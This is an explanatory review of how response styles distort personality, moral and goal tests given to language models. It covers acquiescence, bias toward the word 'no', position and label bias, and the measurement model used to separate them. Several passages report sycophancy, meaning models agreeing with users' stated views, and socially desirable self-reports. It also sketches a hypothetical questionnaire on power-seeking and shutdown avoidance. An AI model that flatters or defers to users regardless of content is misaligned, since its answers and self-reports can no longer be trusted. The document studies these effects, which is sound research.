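# Acquiescence, position bias and label bias in tests of language models

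## What a response style is and how it enters a test score

Researchers now give language models many of the tests that psychologists first wrote for people. Some of these tests measure skill and have right answers, but others have none because they are meant to measure a *trait*, a lasting disposition such as a value, a goal or a taste for risk. To score a trait test, the tester averages the responses and treats the result as a measure of the trait, assuming that the responses depend on what the questions say.

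A model's answers to a test often depend on more than the content of the questions. A model may agree with most statements whatever they say, lean towards the last option in a list, or pick the letter A more often than the answers labelled A would explain. A *response style* is a consistent way of answering that depends on a question's form and not on its content. Psychologists have studied response styles in people since at least the 1940s, but they seem to affect trait test results much more in language models than in people. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. They estimate that response style accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, against 9 to 16% of the variation between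 people.

### Three formats, and two ways to read an answer

Most trait tests for models use one of three formats. The invented items below all concern the same trait, a taste for risk.

- *Rating scale.* "I would rather gamble on a large return than settle for a modest one." The model answers with a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).
- *Yes/no question.* "Would you give up a certain 100 dollars for an even chance of winning 200?" The model answers yes or no.
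- *Lettered choice.* "Which do you prefer? A. 100 dollars for certain. B. An even chance of 200 dollars or nothing." The model answers A or B.

A respondent who loves risk answers 5, yes and B. A respondent with no view on risk gives the same answers if they tend to agree with statements, say yes and choose the last option.

The tester must then turn the model's output into data. The simplest way is to let the model write an answer and read it. This usually works if the tester asks for a single word. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) collected 152,788 yes/no answers from five models, and 99.4% of them were just the one word, with or without a full stop. Some testers also use software that restricts the model's output to valid answers.

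The other way uses the probability that the model assigns to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of a word) before it writes anything. The tester compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the response and takes the more probable one as the answer, or keeps both to measure how much more likely one option is than the other. Testers began doing this with models that could not yet follow instructions. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that a model such as GPT-3 often continued a question with text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so testers ranked the options by probability instead.

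For models that do follow instructions, the two readings can disagree. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared them on multiple-choice questions and found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers and showed more bias towards particular options. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight models predict how individual people had answered political surveys. They presented the options with or without letters and in original or reversed order, then measured how well the answers agreed across these layouts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. For their largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when software restricted the written output to valid options. For models of three billion parameters or fewer, no reading scored above 0.34. These models were playing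 other people, but the choice of readout can also produce part of what looks like a response style when a model answers for itself. It doesn't account for all of it, because Meyer and colleagues read their open-weight models both ways and found signs of response style under both.

### Keying and the measurement model

The rating-scale item above is *forward-keyed*, meaning that agreeing with it counts for the trait. Agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item counts against the trait, for instance "I would rather have a modest return that is safe than gamble on a large one." A person who loves risk agrees with the forward-keyed item and disagrees with the reverse-keyed one, while a person who agrees with statements regardless of their content agrees with both, even though the two answers express contradictory opinions about risk.

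Keying applies to lettered choices too. In the lottery item, the risky option is B. If the tester swaps the options, so that the gamble is A and the certain 100 dollars is B, the item becomes reverse-keyed with respect to the letter B. A risk-lover now chooses A, while a respondent who tends to pick B still chooses B.

Meyer and colleagues put this into a formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads

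x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the response to one item, and m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The respondent's trait is θ (theta), measured in the same units as the scale, so θ = 3 means no leaning either way. The response style b is positive for a pull towards the upper end of the scale and negative for a pull towards the lower end. The last term, ε (epsilon), is noise that varies from one answer to the next.

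For a forward-keyed item k is +1, the midpoints cancel, and the formula becomes x = θ + b + ε. For a reverse-keyed item k is −1, and it becomes x = 2m − θ + b + ε. The trait has changed sign between the two. The response style has not, because k multiplies only the bracket that holds θ and b stands outside it. Some invented respondents show the effect on a scale from 1 to 5, with the noise left out:

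| Respondent | θ | b | Answer to forward-keyed item | Answer to reverse-keyed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes risk, no response style | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| No leaning on risk, tends to agree | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| Slight taste for risk, slight tendency to agree | 3.5 | +0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| No leaning on risk, tends to disagree | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The first three all answer 4 to the forward-keyed item. With that item alone the tester cannot tell them apart, and a hundred more forward-keyed items would not help. It takes a reverse-keyed item to separate them. (How to estimate θ and b for a real model from its answers is a further step.)

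Before averaging, testers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items, so that a 2 becomes a 4 and a high score always means more of the trait. A test with only forward-keyed items then gives a score of θ + b on average, and one with only reverse-keyed items gives θ − b. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is θ + (1 − 2p)b. Take the respondent in the second row, who is neutral on risk but tends to agree. It scores 4 on an all-forward test and looks fond of risk, scores 2 on an all-reverse test and looks cautious, and scores 3.5 when one item in four is reversed. The bias b drops out only when p is one half, which testers call *balanced keying*, and the score is then the true value of 3.

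The same formula holds for yes/no and lettered items if the tester codes no as 0 and yes as 1, or A as 0 and B as 1, with a midpoint of 0.5. Because a single answer can only be 0 or 1, x is best understood as the probability of answering yes or B. A model that picks B 80% of the time, whether the gamble is option A or option B, has θ = 0.5 and b = +0.3.

The formula is deliberately simple. It treats b as a fixed amount that does not vary with the trait, but a real scale has ends, and a respondent already at 5 cannot agree more strongly. It also leaves out styles that do not pull answers towards one end. *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling* lists nine styles that survey researchers distinguish in people, including habits of choosing the extremes and of choosing the middle. Cruder cases do occur, and five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested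 gave the same number to all 300 items, although the questionnaire has nearly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

The estimate of 81 to 90% compares how much models differ from one another in b with how much they differ in θ. It does not mean that four-fifths of any one model's score is response style. If training has made most assistants alike in personality, they differ little in θ, so even moderate differences in b will make up most of the variation. The study's models did cluster near the midpoint on the trait. Some of this clustering may come from the items, since a program has little basis for responding to a statement such as "I like to go to parties."

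### Noise, social desirability and sycophancy

Other things besides response style can distort a test score, and their remedies differ. Noise is the easiest to distinguish from response style because it raises some answers and lowers others, so it shrinks as the tester averages over more items. If the noise in a single answer has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the mean of 100 answers has a standard deviation of 0.1. A response style that shifts each answer by 0.5 still shifts the mean by 0.5 after 100 items. Meyer and colleagues checked that they had not measured noise, and found that each model's response style kept its direction and rough size within a questionnaire.

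*Social desirability* is a pull towards the answer that makes a good impression. Unlike a response style, it depends on the content of the question. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier generation of models a 100-item personality questionnaire, showing them from one to twenty questions at a time. With twenty, when the model could more easily tell that it was taking a personality test, GPT-4's scores on four flattering traits such as conscientiousness rose by 0.7 to 1.0 points on the five-point scale, while its score for neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress) fell from 2.87 to 2.02. A general tendency to agree could not produce these changes on a questionnaire with balanced keying.

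In the formula, social desirability belongs with θ, not b. It makes a model disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", just as real calm would, so balanced keying does not remove it. When Salecha and colleagues reverse-keyed every item, GPT-4's average shift fell by about half. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured the effect directly in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They gave nine models the same questionnaire twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression, and took the difference. The difference was large on rating scales and much smaller when the models had to choose between two equally flattering statements.

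*Sycophancy* is agreement that follows the user's stated view. Okada and colleagues describe it as a desire to please one particular user, whereas social desirability is directed at society's norms in general. In a model's answers, sycophancy can look exactly like *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports how often a model agreed with users who took opposite sides of the same topic. On cats versus dogs, it agreed with one side in 100% of trials and with the other in 95%, which could be sycophancy or acquiescence. On vegetarianism the figures were 85% and 0%, so the model did not agree with every view it was given.

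A test can separate a habit of saying yes from deference to the user by including a version of the question in which the user states no view. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as whether Luna is the better name for a cat, and asked about both options in turn. Some prompts also stated the user's preference ("I've settled on Luna"). That sentence raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. A constant habit of saying yes would affect answers equally with and without the sentence, so it can't explain the difference. But some cues might strengthen the habit. Parikh tested for this with another cue, the tag "right?" at the end of the question, by having models answer with letters instead of yes and no. Much of the extra agreement that older models had shown when the tag was present then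 disappeared.

Most questionnaire items don't state a user's opinion, so sycophancy, in the sense of agreeing with that opinion, can't affect the answers. Training that rewards agreeableness could still give a model a general tendency to answer yes. Meyer and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because such training should push all models the same way, and they found that some leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing. This is a good argument against a single common cause, but it doesn't explain any one model's tendency.

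### Response sets, and tests that agree

The idea predates language models. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that supervisors' ratings of a teacher's intelligence and of the same teacher's voice had a correlation of 0.63 (on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), which was too high to believe. The raters' general impression of the teacher had influenced both. In 1946 Lee Cronbach used the term *response set* for any habit that makes a person answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. Messick (1964), in *Response Sets*, describes a dozen of them, from guessing when in doubt to marking the extremes of a scale. He explains that he and Douglas Jackson had proposed the term "response style" for sets that last over time and carry over from one test to another. He adds that acquiescence affects answers mainly when the respondent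 lacks knowledge or the item is vague. One would therefore expect ample opportunity for acquiescence when a tester asks a language model about political parties.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these observations into a rule for judging tests. They called every test a "trait-method unit" because its score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. Two tests that share a method can therefore agree because of the method alone. In data they used from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The ratings of different qualities correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78. A word-association test measured the same four qualities, but its score for each one correlated with the classmates' rating of that quality at no more than 0.16. Anyone who saw only the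 classmates' ratings would have concluded that courteous children are honest and hard-working.

A tester can make the same mistake when measuring a model's goals. Suppose a model answers three questionnaires, one about gaining influence, one about avoiding shutdown and one about acquiring money, and agreeing always counts towards the goal. A model with no leaning on any of them and a response style of +1 scores 4 out of 5 on all three. Because the scores agree with each other and come out the same on a second run, they look like a coherent wish for power. Across a group of models, the three scores will also rise and fall together, a *spurious correlation* whose size depends on how much the models differ in b and how much in θ. The effect is visible even in people, for whom response style is a small part of the variation. *Mixed-worded scales and acquiescence in educational large-scale assessments*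 (Buchholz, 2022) examined 16 questionnaires from the OECD's international education studies and found that acquiescence altered the associations between what they measured.

Campbell and Fiske argued that agreement between tests counts as evidence to the degree that the methods are independent. With language models, that independence depends on how far a model's response style carries over from one test to another. Meyer and colleagues found response style most stable within a questionnaire and among tests of the same type, and less stable between questionnaires and tasks in which the model makes choices. So if three questionnaires agree but all their items are keyed forward, they may be little better evidence than one. A choice task with the same result adds more, provided that the power-seeking option does not always have the same letter.

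## Acquiescence: agreeing, saying yes and giving the affirmative verdict

Acquiescence is a pull towards agreeing with statements regardless of their content, but this definition is hard to apply to a single model. Suppose a tester describes a kidnapping and asks, "Do you approve of paying the ransom? Answer yes or no." The model answers yes. In a new conversation, the tester tells the same story and asks, "Do you oppose paying the ransom? Answer yes or no." The model answers yes again.

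The two answers contradict each other, so something other than the model's view of ransoms produced at least one of them. The cause could be acquiescence, since the model agreed both times. It could also be a bias towards the word "yes" or towards the option listed first, since the model answered "yes" in both cases and the prompt listed that option first. Either bias would have produced the same answers without any tendency to agree.

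A model that says no to both questions is even harder to interpret. It may lean towards disagreeing, towards the word "no" or towards the last option. It may also have no opinion, since someone neutral about ransoms can truthfully say they neither approve nor oppose. Anyone who counts two "no" answers as bias is assuming that there is no neutral position between approving and opposing.

A simple formula measures the inconsistency without explaining it:

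c = P(yes | approve) + P(yes | oppose) − 1

Here P(yes | approve) and P(yes | oppose) are the shares of "yes" answers to the approve and oppose questions. A model that says yes to the approve question 90% of the time and to the oppose question 10% of the time has c = 0, as does one that says yes to each half the time. A model that says yes to both questions 70% of the time has c = +0.4, one that always says yes has c = +1, and one that always says no has c = −1. In the notation of the measurement model, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the approve question has an expected answer of θ + b and the oppose question 1 − θ + b. The trait θ cancels when these are added, so c = 2b. The formula therefore gives the size and direction of the response style, but doesn't show whether it comes from a tendency to agree, to choose a particular word or to choose a particular position.

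### Four studies that seem to disagree

The earliest study considered here found the bias that a survey researcher would expect. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to three chat models and compared their answers with about a million sets of answers that people had given online. After flipping the scores of reverse-keyed items as usual, they subtracted the average of those scores from the average for the forward-keyed items and called the difference the *agree bias*. Under the measurement model, this difference is (θ + b) − (θ − b), which is again 2b. On the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 5, a program that always answers "strongly agree" would have an agree bias of 4.

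People had an average agree bias close to zero, while GPT-4's was 0.6 points and those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were 1.5 points. A bias of 1.5 points would be very rare among people. GPT-4's was higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but within the human range. In a further experiment, the models answered a second questionnaire while playing many invented characters. When real people fill in this questionnaire, those who agree more with the forward-keyed items on a trait agree less with the reverse-keyed ones. Sühr and colleagues found this pattern only to a limited extent in GPT-4 and not at all in GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, which agreed both that they were outgoing and that they were reserved.

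Two years later, Braun expected to find the same thing in yes/no questions, but did not. He took nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish, and worded each question in five ways. The neutral form offered two named options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. The other four called for "yes" or "no" and asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, "don't you agree that" it was valid, and whether the model disagreed that it was valid. Acquiescent models should have chosen "valid" more often once the question proposed it, but in English the models chose it less often. GPT-4o chose the first option in 2,129 of 3,394 neutral questions, but said yes to only 1,249 when asked about that option alone.

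Braun concluded that models are biased towards answering "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. He found this pattern only in English. In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction.

The evidence for "whether that signals agreement or disagreement" comes from the question with "disagree", and it depends on what one compares it with. Braun compared the number of "no" answers there with the number of times a model had chosen the second option, "void", in the neutral form. But "no, I don't disagree that it is valid" means "valid". Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five models, had chosen the first option 2,915 times in the neutral form, so a consistent model would have answered "no" to the disagree question 2,915 times. It did so 1,390 times. This is a rise of 190% on Braun's baseline and a fall of more than half on the other. His counts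 for English also allow a direct calculation of c, with "agree" and "disagree" in the roles of "approve" and "oppose":

| Model | Said yes to "do you agree?" | Said yes to "do you disagree?" | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

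On this measure four of the five models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o doesn't lean either way. In English, every model applied the label ("valid", "is a definition" and so on) less often in all three unambiguous yes/no forms than in the neutral form, and in the disagree form it did this by saying yes. Part of the gap may come from the neutral form, which always listed that label first, so any bias towards the first option would have made the models choose it more often. Some of the yes answers to "do you disagree?" may also come from confusion, since the question is awkward even for people. Braun's data establish that the form of the question changed the answers a great deal, but not that the models prefer the word "no".

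Unlike Braun's questions, the moral dilemmas in Cheung, Maier and Lieder's *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025) have no correct answers. The models showed a stronger *omission bias* than people, meaning that they usually endorsed doing nothing over acting. This bias alone would make a model say "no" whenever the question is whether to act, so the tester has to rephrase the question to distinguish it from a tendency to answer "no". In a second study, with 490 human participants, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so the phrasing of the question changed the decision even when the physical action was the same. People did not do this. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the effect appeared across models, ways of prompting and types of dilemma.

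In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) asked five models, each playing people from a bank of survey profiles, about 210 value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The models either rated their support from 0 to 10 or answered yes or no. Counting ratings above the midpoint as support, they supported 74.5% of statements on the scale and 60.7% with yes and no. When Lu and colleagues replaced the words with digits, support was 65.7% with 1 for support and 0 for opposition, and 58.7% with the digits swapped. The models still opposed more statements than their ratings implied, even when "no" was not an answer option.

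In their other experiment, on the sentiment of 213 news headlines, Lu and colleagues did find a bias towards the word "no". With the arbitrary letters K and L as answers, assigned both ways round, the models called 24.6% of headlines positive, against 39.9% on a rating scale. Asked "is this headline positive?", they said yes to 23.2%. Asked "is this headline negative?", they said no to 59.3%, so the share of positive verdicts more than doubled when "no" was the positive answer. The two yes shares, 23.2% and 40.7%, give c = −0.36. In this task, then, the models had both a tendency towards negative judgments and a bias towards the word "no". Both favoured the same answer when the question was about positive sentiment. They favoured opposite answers when it was about negative sentiment, and there the bias towards "no" was stronger.

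Comparing ratings with yes/no answers assumes that a model which rates its support at 6 out of 10 should say yes, but a careful respondent might want stronger support before committing. Some of the "negative bias" could therefore be a stricter threshold for saying yes. People show the opposite tendency, however, in a survey of households in Honduras cited by Lu and colleagues, where respondents were 13% more likely to say yes in a binary format than on a scale.

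These results conflict only if they all measure the same tendency. Sühr and colleagues used a rating scale on which agreeing meant choosing a number, so a preference for a particular word could not affect the result. Braun compared a choice between two named options with a question about one of them. Cheung and colleagues reworded moral questions, and Lu and colleagues compared a forced choice with a scale. Each comparison controls for some possible causes and lets others vary, so a model biased towards the word "no" would look acquiescent, nay-saying or neutral depending on the comparison. The models also differ. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tests reasoning about what is probable, found some models strongly biased towards yes and others strongly biased towards no. Meyer and colleagues found leanings in both directions on a questionnaire.

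### Separating the word, the place and the verdict

To find out which cause is at work, a tester has to vary each one while holding the others constant. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) does this for ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models ran with different amounts of reasoning, making 23 configurations, and gave about 1.35 million answers. The questions concern twenty moral dilemmas, most of them taken from Cheung and colleagues, on topics such as ransoms, assisted suicide and overloaded lifeboats. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for a greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Only the question after the story changes. The main results leave out two veterinary dilemmas because some models refused to answer them.

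The design starts by measuring each model's view without yes-or-no questions. The model rates how acceptable each course of action is, on scales from 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with the wording and the direction of the scale varied. The difference between the two ratings is the model's *stance*, which ranges from −1 (entirely for the rule) to +1 (entirely for the greater good).

Next comes the flipped question. "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE" the course of action appear in prompts that are otherwise identical, and comparing the answers gives c. Huang then crosses this with the printed order of the options. Half of the prompts list "yes" before "no" and the other half list "no" before "yes", so there are now two values of c, one for each order. They split as follows:

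position = (c with yes first − c with no first) / 2

word = (c with yes first + c with no first) / 2

A pull towards the first option produces extra yes answers when "yes" comes first and extra no answers when "no" comes first. Its sign changes with the order, so it remains in the subtraction and cancels in the sum. A pull towards the word "no" is the same in both orders, so it cancels in the subtraction and remains in the sum. The two terms add up to c with "yes" first, which is the result of an ordinary test that flips the question but always writes "yes or no". Huang calls this the apparent contrast.

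The word term still mixes a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for the affirmative verdict, since "yes" always gives that verdict. Huang separates the two by replacing the words with letters. The prompt asks whether the model approves and tells it to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Other prompts make B the affirmative answer, change the order of the letters, or ask whether the model opposes, and combining the three changes gives eight versions. A preference for the letter A pushes the model to affirm in half of the versions and deny in the other half, so it cancels out in the average, as does a preference for either position. If the model still affirms more often than it denies, across questions whose affirmative answers contradict each other, it shows *verdict attachment*, a preference for the affirmative verdict that doesn't depend on word, label or position.

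The table uses four invented respondents to show which biases each measurement can tell apart. The last column gives the average excess of affirmative answers in the lettered versions, on the same scale as c.

| Respondent | c, yes printed first | c, no printed first | Verdict attachment, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a view and answers consistently | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the last option | −1 | +1 | 0 |
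| Always writes "yes", but answers by content when there is no "yes" to write | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Always affirms, in whatever code | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The last two respondents get the same result on a test that flips only the question and the printed order. Only the letters distinguish them, and only the last respondent is acquiescent by the definition.

Huang also addresses the worry that a model might say no to both questions because it is neutral, neither approving nor opposing. When he let models answer in their own words, 97.5% of the responses committed to one course. The bias towards "no" also largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced the words, although a neutral respondent would still deny both questions whatever the labels. And two configurations that were near indecision on almost all the dilemmas had very different word terms, −0.70 and −0.03, which neutrality alone can't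 explain.

### Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its thinking mode off had the largest apparent contrast of the 23 configurations, −0.91. Its shares of "yes" to the approve and oppose questions added up to only 9%, so it answered "no" to nearly everything. Its bias towards the word "no" accounts for −0.70 of the contrast, and its bias towards the last option, which was "no", accounts for the other −0.21. When "no" came first, the two biases opposed each other, and the contrast works out at −0.49.

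With letters in place of words, Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was +0.04, which is not distinguishable from zero. It did not prefer to deny things, but it did favour the letter B, at −0.40 on a scale where +1 means always choosing A. These figures are less reliable because many of this configuration's answers were not in a usable form, and the lettered result rests on 11 of the 18 dilemmas. Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking had a weaker form of the same profile, with an apparent contrast of −0.74, a word term of −0.40, a position term of −0.33 and almost no verdict attachment.

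OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning effort set to none, appeared to have little bias by comparison. Its apparent contrast was −0.08 and its word term −0.03, both indistinguishable from zero. But with letters as labels, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest that Huang measured in any configuration. Huang also reports Luna's average stance in the lettered versions. Together, the two figures imply that Luna answered "do you approve?" affirmatively about 57% of the time and "do you oppose?" affirmatively about 85% of the time. Luna also preferred the affirmative verdict when the labels were the digits 1 and 2, plus and minus signs, or either of two other pairs, at every level of reasoning, by between +0.16 and +0.42. Claude Sonnet 5 had a verdict attachment of +0.26 without thinking, and GPT-5.4-mini had one of +0.22 with reasoning effort set to none.

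A test that only flips the question would therefore rank Sonnet 4.5 worst and Luna among the best. Huang's explanation is that every version of a yes/no question includes the affirmative verdict, so swapping words and places can't expose a preference for it. This is incomplete, because a preference for affirming should produce "yes" to both approve and oppose, and so raise c, as it does for the last respondent in the table. Luna's word term is near zero despite a verdict attachment of +0.42. A pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no" would cancel the attachment, if the two simply add. Alternatively, answering in code may change how the model handles the question, so that the attachment exists only in the coded task. The yes/no crossing can't distinguish these two explanations, because "yes" always gives the affirmative verdict there.

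Huang also reran the battery on three configurations with reworded question pairs. The original pairs changed only the verb, asking whether the model approves or opposes one course. The new pairs ask about two complementary courses, for example whether to pay the ransom and whether to refuse. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with A and B, from +0.38 to +0.07 with the digits, and from +0.39 to +0.13 with the plus and minus signs. None of the three new values is distinguishable from zero. In the ordinary yes/no form, however, a lean towards "no" appeared, with the word term going from −0.03 to −0.29. The change in wording is the likely cause, because repeating identical prompts on different days moved Luna's average stance by far less.

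A general preference for affirming should not depend on whether the question says "oppose" or describes the other course, so part of Luna's preference seems to come from the pair of verbs. Perhaps it treats "do you oppose this?" as asking whether it has serious objections, which anyone facing a real dilemma has about either course. Huang himself limits the +0.42 to the version with the changed verb. The recast questions had the opposite effect on the two Claude configurations, increasing their bias towards "no". Haiku's apparent contrast went from −0.74 to −0.94, and Sonnet 4.5's from −0.91 to −0.96.

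Huang found at least one bias distinguishable from zero in each of the 23 configurations. Some of the 276 biases he measured would pass that test by chance, but after he corrected for their number and ignored biases smaller than 0.05, 20 configurations still had at least one. Neither the newest nor the largest models were consistently the least biased.

### What reasoning changed

A model sees only one of the two questions at a time, so it may not notice that it is contradicting itself even if it reasons before answering. Huang found that reasoning reduced some of the biases and left others in place, and that asking for reasoning often did not produce any. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning on 99.1% of calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 96.5% and Luna on 60.5%. Even when Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used only seven. A tester who reports only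 the setting may therefore describe two conditions as different when the model reasoned in neither.

Where models did reason at length, the large apparent contrasts shrank, by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. At maximum reasoning, Opus 5 had small values for every kind of pull. Sonnet 4.6's position term went from −0.13 to −0.02 with maximum reasoning, but its pull towards a word remained. That comparison is a little uncertain, because Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, and the service behind a model's name can change in that time.

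As Luna's reasoning effort rose from none to low to high, its apparent contrast stayed flat at −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. A test that only flipped the question would have shown no effect of reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini's verdict attachment first worsened, from +0.22 at no effort to +0.32 at low effort, then fell to +0.12 at high effort.

Dropping the answer code had a larger effect than asking models to think. When models stated their decision in free text and another model classified it, the classified stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded ratings.

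### Whether acquiescence is one thing

Researchers who study people can speak of acquiescence without asking whether a respondent prefers the word "yes", but the evidence on language models does not support a single name. Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no" follows the printed word and fades when the word is removed. The models tested by Lu and colleagues opposed value statements even when the answers were digits, so their bias was in the judgment or its threshold. Luna's preference for affirming persists when the labels change but mostly disappears when the question changes. The agree bias found by Sühr and colleagues could be true acquiescence, but they didn't vary the scale to rule out a preference for its upper numbers. As far as anyone can tell, these tendencies have different causes, and they can run in opposite directions in one model.

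The size of these effects also depends on the questions. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports the same c for ten models on 240 short moral stories, and its absolute value never exceeded 0.066 when nobody disputed the model's answer. Haiku 4.5, one of the ten, had an order-balanced c of −0.40 on the dilemmas. The stories were easier, and on most of them the models gave the same verdict in all 21 preliminary trials. A bias of a given strength changes few answers when a model's answers are consistent and many when they are closely divided. (Huang fits a curve to separate the strength of the bias from the consistency of the answers, which matters for interpreting an even split.) The transcripts also already contained a verdict from the model before the yes/no question, and a model tends to stick to its earlier answer.

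The bias reappeared under pressure from a user. Huang and Zhang added a line to the transcript that either stated the opposite opinion or challenged the answer, and compared the result with the same transcript without the line. Across 90 combinations of model and line, c moved detectably towards "no" in 37 and towards "yes" in 9. The largest shift was 26 percentage points, in Sonnet 4.6, when the user claimed to be certain. Some of this may be a side effect of models changing their verdicts. A changed verdict is a "no" in one phrasing and a "yes" in the other, and the two cancel exactly only if both phrasings have room to move. Still, the results mean that a tester can't measure a model's bias in a neutral setting and subtract it from answers given under pressure.

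The term "acquiescence" seems best reserved for a tendency to agree that persists when the tester changes the answer word, the label, the printed position and the wording of the question. No model in these studies has clearly met that standard. Luna came closest, but its tendency to agree did not persist when the wording changed. It is better to report only the share of "yes" answers, whether high or low, until the tester has crossed the factors that could cause it.

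The distinction affects the results of a test of goals. Suppose a tester asks Sonnet 4.5, with thinking off, "Would you accept more authority over this project?" and it answers "no". Going by Huang's figures, it would very likely also have answered "no" to "Would you turn down more authority over this project?" A tester who asked only the first question would have judged the model unambitious. In a multiple-choice version with A for yes and B for no, the model's tendency to choose B would have led to the same verdict, and the agreement between the two formats would have looked like confirmation.

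## Position bias and label bias in lettered choices

An option's place and its marker can each influence a model's answer, regardless of the option's content. *Position bias* is a tendency to choose the option printed in a given place, such as first or last, whatever its marker. *Label bias* is a tendency to choose the option with a given marker, such as the letter A, wherever it is printed. Nearly every lettered test prints A first and continues in alphabetical order, so letter and place coincide. A model that answers D to a four-option question has also chosen the last option, and the answer alone can't show whether the letter, the place or the content led to the choice.

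Position bias and label bias are hard to tell apart, as a small audit shows. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the answers. On 50 multiple-choice questions, the system answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. If the correct answers were spread evenly, each letter should have come up 12 or 13 times. D was also the last option, so Chauhan could not tell whether the model preferred the letter or the position. To reduce the bias, Chauhan asked each question three times, with the option texts in their original order, reversed and rotated, and took the majority answer. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

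Moving the texts while the letters stayed in place still doesn't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of position, because whatever text came last was again labelled D. The surplus of Ds is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because much of it came from the answer key. After the correction the model still answered D 20 times, and it got 46 of 50 answers right, so at least 16 of those Ds were correct and the key contained at least 16 Ds. The better evidence of a bias is that four answers changed when the order changed, all from wrong to right.

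A test of values has no answer key, so if a model picks the last option 22 times out of 50, the tester can't check whether it simply preferred those options.

### Moving letters and contents separately

To tell position bias from label bias, the tester has to vary each option's letter and position separately. In the lottery question, the model chooses between 100 dollars for certain and a gamble. With A printed first, the gamble can be either A or B, which gives two layouts. Printing B first gives two more. The table shows how often three invented models choose the gamble in each layout. Without any bias, all three would choose it 60% of the time.

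| First line | Second line | Pull towards the letter B | Pull towards the last place | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Certain 100 dollars | B. Gamble | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A. Gamble | B. Certain 100 dollars | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| B. Certain 100 dollars | A. Gamble | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| B. Gamble | A. Certain 100 dollars | 80% | 40% | 60% |

An ordinary swap produces only the first two layouts, and the three models give identical answers in both. The models can be distinguished only by their answers in the last two layouts.

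Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, ran a test of this kind on 20 models of the time. They first measured how accuracy changed when they moved the correct answers. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, LLaMA-30B answered 53.1% of questions correctly in the original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was at A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was at D. With all the correct answers at A, LLaMA-30B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been 14 points ahead in the original order. On 1,000 questions with 250 correct answers on each letter, LLaMA-30B chose A most often, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often.

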